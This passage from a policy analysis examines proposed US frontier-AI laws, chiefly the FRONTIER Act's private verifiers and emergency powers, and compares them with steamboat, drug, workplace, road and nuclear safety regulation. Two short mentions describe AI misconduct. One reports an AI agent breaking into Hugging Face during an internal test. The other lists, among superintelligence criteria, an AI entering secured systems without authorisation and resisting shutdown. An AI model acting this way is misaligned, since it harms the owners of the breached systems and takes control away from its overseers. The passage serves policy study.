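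The bill does not expressly require developers to follow an IVO's recommendations. A developer could face penalties for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not responding to its report, but these are procedural failures. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might allow the office to demand fixes. However, that phrase is in the part of the bill on licensing IVOs, and a court could decide that it applies only to them. The developer would face some public pressure because it would have to publish a redacted version of the IVO's report. But if the danger wasn't imminent, the developer might be able to keep operating a model that its own IVO had found inadequately protected.

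The Under Secretary mostly judges whether IVOs are fit to assess AI models, rather than judging the models directly. To license an IVO, the office must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is good enough to ensure that the models it assesses reach the required standard. The plan sets out the applicant's tests and methods, how it will recommend corrections and how it will keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

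The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems. It also means the Under Secretary needs enough expertise to recognise a poor assessment, since applying the rule requires judging whether the models were safe enough.

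### How safe is safe enough?

The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard under section 2 if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and size of both.

The bill doesn't give a formula, but expected value is one natural way to apply this test. Let *b* be the model's expected benefit, *p* the probability that it causes a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and *L* the loss if it does. The safeguards are acceptable when

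*b* > *p* × *L*

The test allows more danger from more useful models. Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion (all figures here are invented). If its expected benefit is $20 billion, it passes when the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. If its expected benefit is $100 billion, the limit rises to 10%.

The FRONTIER Act's test is a real adequacy test, but an unusual one for safety law. It compares a model's total benefit with its total risk, not the benefit of another safeguard with its cost. In negligence cases, US courts often ask whether the defendant failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A highly profitable model that lacks one cheap safeguard could fail that test but pass the FRONTIER Act's. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to weigh lives against money. Applicants for an IVO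 licence would have to propose answers in their plans, and the Under Secretary would accept or reject them.

Counting benefits has some merit, because a law that required developers to eliminate catastrophic risk might rule out every highly capable model, including ones that help defenders find security flaws. However, nobody can currently estimate *p* with much confidence, and two competent IVOs could disagree by a factor of ten or more. Developers choose their own IVO, so they would have a reason to prefer the one with the lower estimates.

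### The emergency order

Section 8 allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires a full written finding, lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. The developer can seek a hearing and, after a final order, go to court.

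The Secretary's test doesn't mention benefits. It may also be easier to meet than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model presents a catastrophic risk today even if nobody expects a disaster soon. A company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a court might well agree.

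Under the bill, an IVO, which is a private organisation, must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before deciding whether to act, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement and isn't required to act. Developers below the top tier have no IVO, so the Secretary would have to learn of such a risk in some other way, such as an incident report.

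Section 8 would also restrict the government, because it would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The government has already intervened without such a law, when it forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

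### The argument over private verifiers

King's main argument for IVOs is that they can adapt. Congress would otherwise have to write today's technical standards into law, and these could soon be out of date. He also thinks licensed organisations could attract people who wouldn't join a government agency, such as former engineers from AI companies. IVOs build on the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023, in which government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

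King expects competition to reward quality, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. But a developer may want a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent leniency through the threat of losing a licence, rules on conflicts of interest, and an annual report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent. Whether this is enough depends largely on how willing the Under Secretary is to revoke licences when only a few IVOs exist, because revoking one could leave a developer with nobody to assess it.

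Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objects instead that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His argument seems most persuasive for nuclear and biological weapons, where an assessor may need classified information to recognize dangerous help.

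### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs under the draft, with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The draft would have required every large frontier developer, defined as one with over $500 million in revenue, to have an IVO check its compliance and the adequacy of its framework.

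The FRONTIER Act therefore reserves the adequacy assessment for a smaller group of companies, but it adds the emergency order, which the draft doesn't include. Under the draft, an IVO could have found a developer's safeguards inadequate, but no official would have gained a new power to suspend the model.

Much of the criticism concerned preemption, where federal law overrides state law. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

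The July bill overrides state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but has no three-year limit. States couldn't impose new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. The bill could therefore stop New York's new office from using its rulemaking power to demand more of developers than federal law does. Critics of the June draft still preferred the July bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the new version, the FRONTIER Act, as the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced.

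### Who would decide under the rival proposals?

| Proposal | Who decides | By what test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | The federal government, with a judge's approval | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Before or after release |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Before release |
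| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Whether the system has caused a serious incident of a listed kind | After an incident |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy tests models, but Congress would decide on any permanent system | No fixed pass mark | Before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a definition in the law | Whether the model has listed capabilities | Before release |

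Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft among lawmakers. The draft uses nearly the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act, but the government would need a judge's approval to block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision in court later. Anthropic's version offers more protection against an official who misuses the power or misunderstands the technology, but would add some delay in an emergency. The company also wants developers to test their most powerful models, submit them to independent evaluation and publish findings. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

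Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, comes closest to a licence for each model. Developers would give the NSA access before release, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a dangerous model could be released because the agency had too few staff to evaluate it in time.

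The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the government step in after something has gone wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

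Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most advanced systems could not release them without first taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but the systems wouldn't have to reach a particular score. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress. This is reasonable if nobody yet knows what the pass mark should be, but in the meantime a developer could cooperate fully and still release a model that had performed alarmingly.

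A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Because Congress would set these criteria, officials would have less discretion over what to ban, but they would still have to decide what counts as speeding up research, which many existing models arguably do.

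People outside Congress have made proposals too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint in August. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. US stockbrokers already pay for an organisation like this, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel its members under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI body without such supervision would depend for its income on the companies whose models it judged, and could probably stop a release only if the developer agreed.

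### Objections to any licensing or vetting

Some critics oppose requiring permission at all. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that people should generally be free to try new technologies, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. He makes an exception where there is a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. The dispute over frontier AI is largely about whether that exception applies. Unlike bias or unreliability, which can be corrected after a product's release, deaths from an engineered pandemic can't be reversed.

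President Trump's administration has also avoided compulsory vetting. His executive order of 2 June set up the voluntary testing framework, and MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly rules out using the framework as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The industry's objections are partly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard instead of many state laws. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what vetting a few frontier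 models would cost.

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these objections because it licenses verifiers, not developers or models. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to reject a company for being unsafe. Developers also don't need approval before each release. The usual complaint that licences protect established companies is weaker here, since the most expensive duties apply only to the largest developers.

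A more practical weakness of vetting before release is that a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, as the Hugging Face breach illustrates. A reviewer who first sees the model shortly before release would be too late to prevent that harm. The IVO's continuing assessment under the FRONTIER Act is better suited to this problem, at least for developers in the top tier.

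### Prospects after the November elections

None of these bills has become law. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and neither appears to have voted on it since. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI legislation before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, and Lieu wants the same for the AI Kill Switch Act.

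Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A bill that requires developers to seek approval before release would probably need either the president's support or many Republican votes.

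On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one, so states could keep or adopt stricter rules. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan hasn't released the full text, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, so she may go ahead without him.

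## What do regulators achieve, and miss, when they only check compliance?

Compliance checks can reduce harm considerably when the rules cover the main hazards and the inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect. They work badly when companies can choose a lenient inspector, and they miss hazards that the rules leave out. US steamboat history mostly illustrates the value of good rules and independent inspectors. The history of US drug law shows more clearly what happens when officials can act only when a company breaks a rule.

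### Steamboats under the 1838 Act

In the early nineteenth century, steamboats carried much of the traffic on American rivers, and their boilers sometimes exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. In April 1838, an explosion on the *Moselle*, near Cincinnati, killed 151. Three months later, Congress passed the first federal safety regulation, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

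The Act relied on certificates. A boat's owner applied to a federal judge, who appointed one or more "skilled and competent" inspectors. They had to examine the hull once a year and the boilers every six months, and certify whether in their opinion the boat was seaworthy and the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid each inspector $5 per inspection, gave a copy of the boiler certificate to the customs official who issued the boat's licence, and posted another copy on board. Running a boat without a licence carried a $500 penalty.

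The inspectors' question was broad enough that answering it properly would have required an adequacy assessment. But the Act didn't define "fit", tell inspectors what tests to run, or create an agency to supervise them. The customs official only had to check that the owner had a certificate, and nobody in government had the job of finding out whether the certified boilers were safe.

In 1848 Edmund Burke, the commissioner of patents, reported to the Senate on why steamboat boilers kept exploding. According to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw (2008), Burke found that the judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain could pick an inspector who knew least about the part of the boat most likely to fail. Because boats passed through many districts, captains could look for the most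 lenient inspector on the route, and inspectors competed for the $5 fees. Langlois and colleagues add that even a thorough visual inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test.

The threat of punishment didn't make up for the poor inspections. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could go to prison for up to ten years, but juries would not convict them of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the Act's first decade. Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted escaped all or part of their penalties.

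Some of the Act's more specific rules were wrong, and an inspector who strictly enforced them could have made a boat more dangerous. One required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the steam pressure down. Most explosions happened at or near docks, but a common cause was a shortage of water. The pumps that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Opening the valve didn't refill the boiler, and may sometimes have set off an explosion. Another rule required iron rods or chains in place of steering ropes. These made boats so hard to manoeuvre that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

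The 1838 system resembles some current proposals for AI, in which developers choose and pay their own auditors. Like the FRONTIER Act, the 1838 Act tried to prevent conflicts of interest by barring inspectors who had a stake in making engines or boilers. This didn't help much, because an inspector who failed too many boats could still expect to lose business to a more lenient one.

### What the 1852 Act added

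In 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a new system for steamboats that carried passengers:

- The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, each with a salary of $1,500 a year. They oversaw local inspectors, who also received fixed pay, with separate specialists for hulls and boilers.
- Inspectors filled each boiler with cold water under pressure to see whether it would hold. The test pressure for a high-pressure boiler had to be one and a half times the pressure at which it would normally run.
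- Boilers needed an adequate supply of water whether or not the boat was moving, and makers had to stamp their iron plates to show the quality.
- Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence or lack of skill.
- If one local board refused to approve a boat, no other board could inspect it until the owner had fixed the problem.

The Act was partly a better compliance regime. It ran to 14 pages, compared with three in 1838, and much of the extra text was prescriptive rules. But Congress also gave the inspectors something close to a safety mandate. They could not approve a boiler that was dangerous from "any other cause", even if it met the listed requirements, and they had to keep checking boats for new defects between annual inspections.

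The supervising inspectors met as a board and filled gaps in the law. For example, they required wood-burning boats to have spark arresters and cabins to have notices explaining where passengers could find life preservers. The board also suspected that leaving ferries, tugs and freight boats under the 1838 Act was contributing to collisions with passenger boats, but those vessels were outside its remit, so it could only ask Congress to extend the law.

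### Did the steamboat laws save lives?

Langlois and colleagues compiled yearly rates of explosions and deaths per person-mile (one passenger or crew member travelling one mile) on the western rivers. The table gives simple averages of those rates.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.4 | 28.6 |
| 1839–1852 | 0.9 | 8.8 |
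| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Steamboats had been getting safer for years before Congress passed the weak 1838 Act. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, they found no measurable effect from the Act. Without that adjustment, both laws appear to have worked, and even the 1838 Act appears to have cut deaths by more than two-thirds.

They did find one from the 1852 Act. Their model for the logarithm of the explosion rate *E* has roughly this form:

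ln *E* = (time trend, age of the fleet and crowding) − 1.049 × *D*

*D* is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. Since *e* to the power of −1.049 is about 0.35, explosions were about 65% less frequent than the other factors would predict. The same method gives a reduction of about 83% in deaths, but the model fits deaths much worse, probably because one bad explosion could kill over a hundred people. Placing the change in 1848 or 1850 instead gave no statistically significant effect, which makes it more likely that something important happened around 1852.

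Part of the benefit may have been that improvements came sooner than they otherwise would have. In 1853 the explosion rate was 77% below what Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend. By 1860 it was only 42% below, because the projected rate had kept falling.

The law's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes. Shortly before 1852, many boats acquired a new kind of pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was stopped. The government had also just printed 10,000 copies of Edmund Burke's report, which summarised experiments on the causes of explosions. Langlois and colleagues attribute the shift after 1852 largely to the law, especially its pressure tests, but suggest that government research may have done more for safety overall.

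Their paper is a reply to a 1966 history by John G. Burke, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, which describes a failing unregulated industry that Congress eventually brought under control. The falling accident rate counts against that story, though it doesn't mean people at the time should have been content to wait. Mashaw notes that the board reported a 75% fall in loss of life after the first year, but declined to say whether this was due to the law or to luck. Luck probably helped, since the death rate on the western rivers in 1853 was the lowest in the whole series, and the rate the following year was 11 times higher.

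If pressure tests produced most of the safety gains from the steamboat laws, those laws are fairly strong evidence for compliance checks. The test requirement was a prescriptive rule, and it worked because engineers understood the hazard, the test measured it directly and the inspector had no financial reason to pass a weak boiler. For frontier AI models, engineers mostly lack that understanding of the hazards, and tests mostly don't measure them directly.

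### Drugs and the missing rule

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated drugs, such as those that fell below official standards of purity, and misbranded drugs, which had false or misleading labels. It didn't require companies to test a drug for safety or to tell the government before selling it. A new drug could be poisonous and still legal, as long as its maker described it accurately.

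In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It sold the product as Elixir Sulfanilamide, and about a hundred people died, many of them children.

Officials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down and seized the remaining stock. The 1906 Act did not let them seize a product just for being dangerous, so they charged that the label was false, because an "elixir" must contain alcohol and this product had none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for the seizure.

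The officials clearly wanted to prevent deaths, but they could act only because of an accident of wording, which became useful only after people had begun to die. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, since a developer can comply by accurately describing weak safeguards.

After the diethylene glycol poisonings, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A ban on diethylene glycol in medicines would have prevented a repeat of the same accident, but not a poisoning with a different solvent. The FDA could refuse a company's application, but if it did nothing within a set period, the company could go ahead. Officials now had to consider whether a drug was dangerous as well as whether its label was true.

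The next major change followed the disaster caused by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the US. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the US application for the FDA, repeatedly asked the company for more evidence of safety and never let the drug go on sale, although the company had distributed samples to American doctors for trials. The 1906 Act did not require companies to apply before selling a drug, so under that law she could not have blocked thalidomide this way.

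In 1962 Congress required companies to provide substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a new drug worked. It also tightened the rules on trials and ended approval by default, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve their drugs. Under the 1938 Act, an overworked or inattentive FDA could let a dangerous drug onto the market by missing a deadline. The drawback of the change is that the same delay now keeps a useful drug from patients.

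The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation, considers this control over market entry critical to the agency's effectiveness. The FDA's improvement therefore came from a broader mandate and stronger powers together, and we can't tell from this history how much a broader mandate would have achieved alone. A broad mandate also doesn't guarantee that officials will notice a hazard, as the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes illustrate.

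### The California inspections

Better evidence on routine inspections comes from workplace safety. Their effect is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison could make it look as if inspections cause injuries. California's workplace safety agency made a fairer comparison possible by randomly choosing some of the workplaces to inspect.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared changes in injuries and business results over time at 409 of these workplaces and at 409 similar, eligible ones that the agency hadn't picked. Levine (2012) reported in testimony to a House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or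 wages, and no sign that inspections made firms more likely to close.

This is an impressive result for something as ordinary as an inspection. But the study covered only about 800 workplaces, so it could have missed a small effect on jobs or sales. Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections* (2012), a summary for managers, also notes that the sample consisted of single-plant firms. A large company with many sites might respond differently.

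The same researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, which used a lottery to choose which workplaces with unusually high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% over four years. This fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), so Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, calls it highly suggestive rather than strong evidence. The study again found no significant effect on business results.

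The federal estimate is probably a little low, because only about 80% of the chosen workplaces had an inspection, while inspectors visited 24% of the others within the following three years. Even so, the estimate suggests that the 9% figure from California may be unusually high, although the two studies counted different kinds of injury. The federal inspections still look like good value. Each cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

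Both studies compare inspection with no inspection. Neither compares inspectors who only check rules with inspectors who have a wider duty to prevent harm, so the studies show that checks can be worthwhile, but not that a narrow mandate is better than a broad one. Workplace injuries are also common enough to count, and many have familiar causes that a written rule can address. An inspection that prevents some falls and machine injuries may do nothing about a rare explosion. AI regulators who worry about catastrophic risk, however, may go years without seeing a catastrophe and have no good way to tell whether their checks work.

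### Where narrow checks do well

Steamboat regulation illustrates several practical advantages of narrow checks, partly because the 1852 Act mixed precise rules with open-ended judgements.

When regulators only check compliance with specific rules, people can tell in advance what will be allowed. The owner of a new boiler 42 inches across, with good iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, could know that it would be allowed to run at up to 110 pounds per square inch if it passed a test at 165. An engineer who wanted a licence had to satisfy inspectors about his "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience", which was much harder to prepare for.

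Measurable requirements make equal treatment easier, because a pressure gauge gives much the same reading in Boston as in St Louis. But when the law told inspectors to license pilots who were skilful and trustworthy, the supervising inspectors soon found that districts were applying different standards. They then required each pilot to get approval from every local board along his route, which was more consistent but also more work for everyone.

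Compliance checks are inexpensive because an inspector can learn to carry out a standard boiler test without knowing how to design a boiler, and can repeat the test many times. Inspectors still need some discretion, but they don't have to work out what safety requires from scratch each time.

**Courts can review compliance checks more easily than broader judgments.** A judge can easily tell whether an inspector tested a boiler at the required pressure, but would struggle to decide whether a boat was "suitable" for its route. This difference has mattered more in the US since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore recommends that a law creating an AI agency explicitly give the agency the power to interpret ambiguous terms.

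Precise rules don't always prevent favouritism. Mashaw cites Mark Twain's account of a pilots' association on the Mississippi. Twain wrote that the law required two licensed pilots to sign each new pilot's application. Once every licensed pilot had joined, the association could decide who entered the trade, and it stopped new pilots from qualifying. Anyone who checked the applications would have found that the association was following the rule.

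### How a weak rule can reduce safety

So far, the worst outcome of a narrow check has usually been a missed danger. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to argue that a rule can also make products less safe, even if every company obeys it. In the paper's game, a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two companies share the revenue from the finished product.

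In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer first brings the product to safety level *g*, at a cost of *g*². The specialist then raises it to a final level *f*, at a cost of (*f* − *g*)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *f*. Laufer and colleagues allow other coefficients for costs and revenue, but setting them all to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally.

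Without regulation, each company does best by adding 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Each earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. The developer has no reason to stop investing in safety, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the developer's share of the revenue would fall to 0.125.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.4. The companies already exceed this level. But if the developer spends nothing on safety, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.4 by itself or leave the market. It stays, because it would still make a profit of 0.04. The developer receives half of 0.4, or 0.2, and has no costs. That is more than the 0.1875 it made before the rule, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

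The rule has this effect because it protects the developer from the consequences of cutting back. A regulator who checked only for compliance would find that every product met the standard and might conclude that the rule had succeeded.

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some rule of this kind backfires, provided costs rise with the square of the effort. The backfiring standard is always below the level of safety the companies would have reached without regulation. A standard at or above that level can't reduce safety in the model, though an impossibly high one would drive the companies out of the market. But a regulator may not know what the companies would have done anyway, and may choose a low standard because it seems cautious.

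The regulator can solve this problem by setting standards for both companies. In the same example, requiring the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1 doubles the safety of the finished product and raises each company's profit to 0.25. Both companies wanted to invest more if the other did too, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

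The model depends on some strong assumptions, including that the regulator can measure safety exactly and that companies always comply or leave. Another is that customers notice safety and pay for it, but the victims of an engineered pandemic might have no connection to the product's buyers. The most important assumption is that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A hospital software company can test an AI model's medical advice, but it probably can't remove the model's knowledge of how to build a weapon. The paper is also purely theoretical, with no data on how real developers have responded to regulation.

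Current US laws on frontier AI mostly regulate the developer, so they don't create the exact conditions under which regulation backfires in the model. In one of the paper's examples, with three specialists, regulating only the developer improved safety slightly for all of them, while regulating only the specialists reduced it for two of the three. The result applies more to rules on particular uses of AI, such as a state law on AI in hiring or medicine. If legislators set the standard in such a law too low and ask nothing of the developer, inspectors could report full compliance while the products become less safe.

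## How have regulators with broad safety duties performed?

Regulators with broad safety duties have often ended up doing something narrower. Court defeats pushed the US road safety agency away from writing standards. The nuclear regulator came to treat compliance with its rules as safety, and the aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing's employees to judge Boeing's aircraft. The offshore drilling regulator also leased out the seabed and collected the royalties. But flying has become far safer under regulators with broad duties, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement they caused.

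People who design AI oversight already use some of these agencies as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of the works on domestic safety treat the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as possible models, and Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic.

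### Road safety and the courts

In 1966 Congress unanimously passed a law creating the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its main job was to write standards for new vehicles to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents, injury and death. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that Congress expected the agency to make manufacturers develop safety features they wouldn't otherwise have pursued, and to put safety ahead of cost. Almost as an afterthought, Congress also let it oversee recalls of defective vehicles.

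Manufacturers could challenge NHTSA's standards in court before anyone had tried to comply with them. Between 1968 and 1978, the agency lost six of the ten cases about its standards. Two of the defeats concerned its most ambitious projects, on antilock brakes and on airbags and other devices that protect people who don't buckle up. The law said that standards had to be "practicable" and "objective", and judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology would work. That evidence was almost impossible to get, because the agency was requiring technologies that few cars had yet, and manufacturers had no reason to produce the evidence while they were fighting the standard.

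The defeats came just as NHTSA was moving from prescribing components to setting goals, which would have left manufacturers to find the technology. An AI regulator could have similar trouble if it required a safeguard that no developer had built, since developers could argue that nobody had shown it to be practicable.

Judges were much friendlier to recalls. NHTSA had to show only that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times. It didn't have to explain the failures or show that they had hurt anyone, and it could count failures that owners had caused by foreseeable misuse, such as overloading. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles under the agency's supervision between 1966 and 1970, and over 39 million between 1976 and 1980.

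Congress pushed the agency in the same direction. A court had struck down most of a standard but happened to leave in force its provision for a device that stopped a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Supporters estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned it, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same law strengthened NHTSA's power over recalls.

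By the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely stopped writing major standards. This would matter less if recalls prevented many accidents, but there is little sign that they do. In a survey of 5,471 crashes published in 2008, NHTSA attributed only 2.4% to the condition of the vehicle. Some of those involved worn tyres or poor maintenance, which a recall wouldn't have fixed. McDonald (2009) wrote in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* that nobody, including NHTSA, knew whether the benefits of recalls justified their costs. Mashaw and Harfst, however, cite an economic model in which recalling a type of car cut its accidents by about 10% on average. But a recall only restores a faulty car to its intended design, while a standard can make every new car safer in a crash.

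Scholars dispute how much of this the courts caused. In 1990 Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, blamed the legal environment rather than pressure from the car industry. Their later account adds that, from the 1980s, White House reviewers delayed rules, presidents appointed leaders with little enthusiasm for the agency's mission, and a powerful House committee chairman blocked attempts to revive its work on standards. Coglianese has told a Senate subcommittee that the data don't support the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules ignores what the rules require.

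Since about 2000 NHTSA has written more rules, but most require features that manufacturers were already adding to many cars. Manufacturers rarely sue over such rules, and the rules may make little difference to safety. Although road death rates have fallen sharply since 1966, the agency's own research suggests that much of the fall would have happened without new safety technology.

The recall power has proved more adaptable than its drafters could have known. NHTSA now publishes non-binding policies on automated vehicles, and companies know it could demand a recall if they ignored a hazard. A broadly worded power to require fixes would be useful to an AI regulator for the same reason.

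### Nuclear power and the rulebook

US law makes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but doesn't define the phrase. The agency has strong powers to carry out this broad duty, since it can refuse a licence or order a reactor to shut down. In practice, it presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations.

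On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of the reactors. The operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but this remains the worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant.

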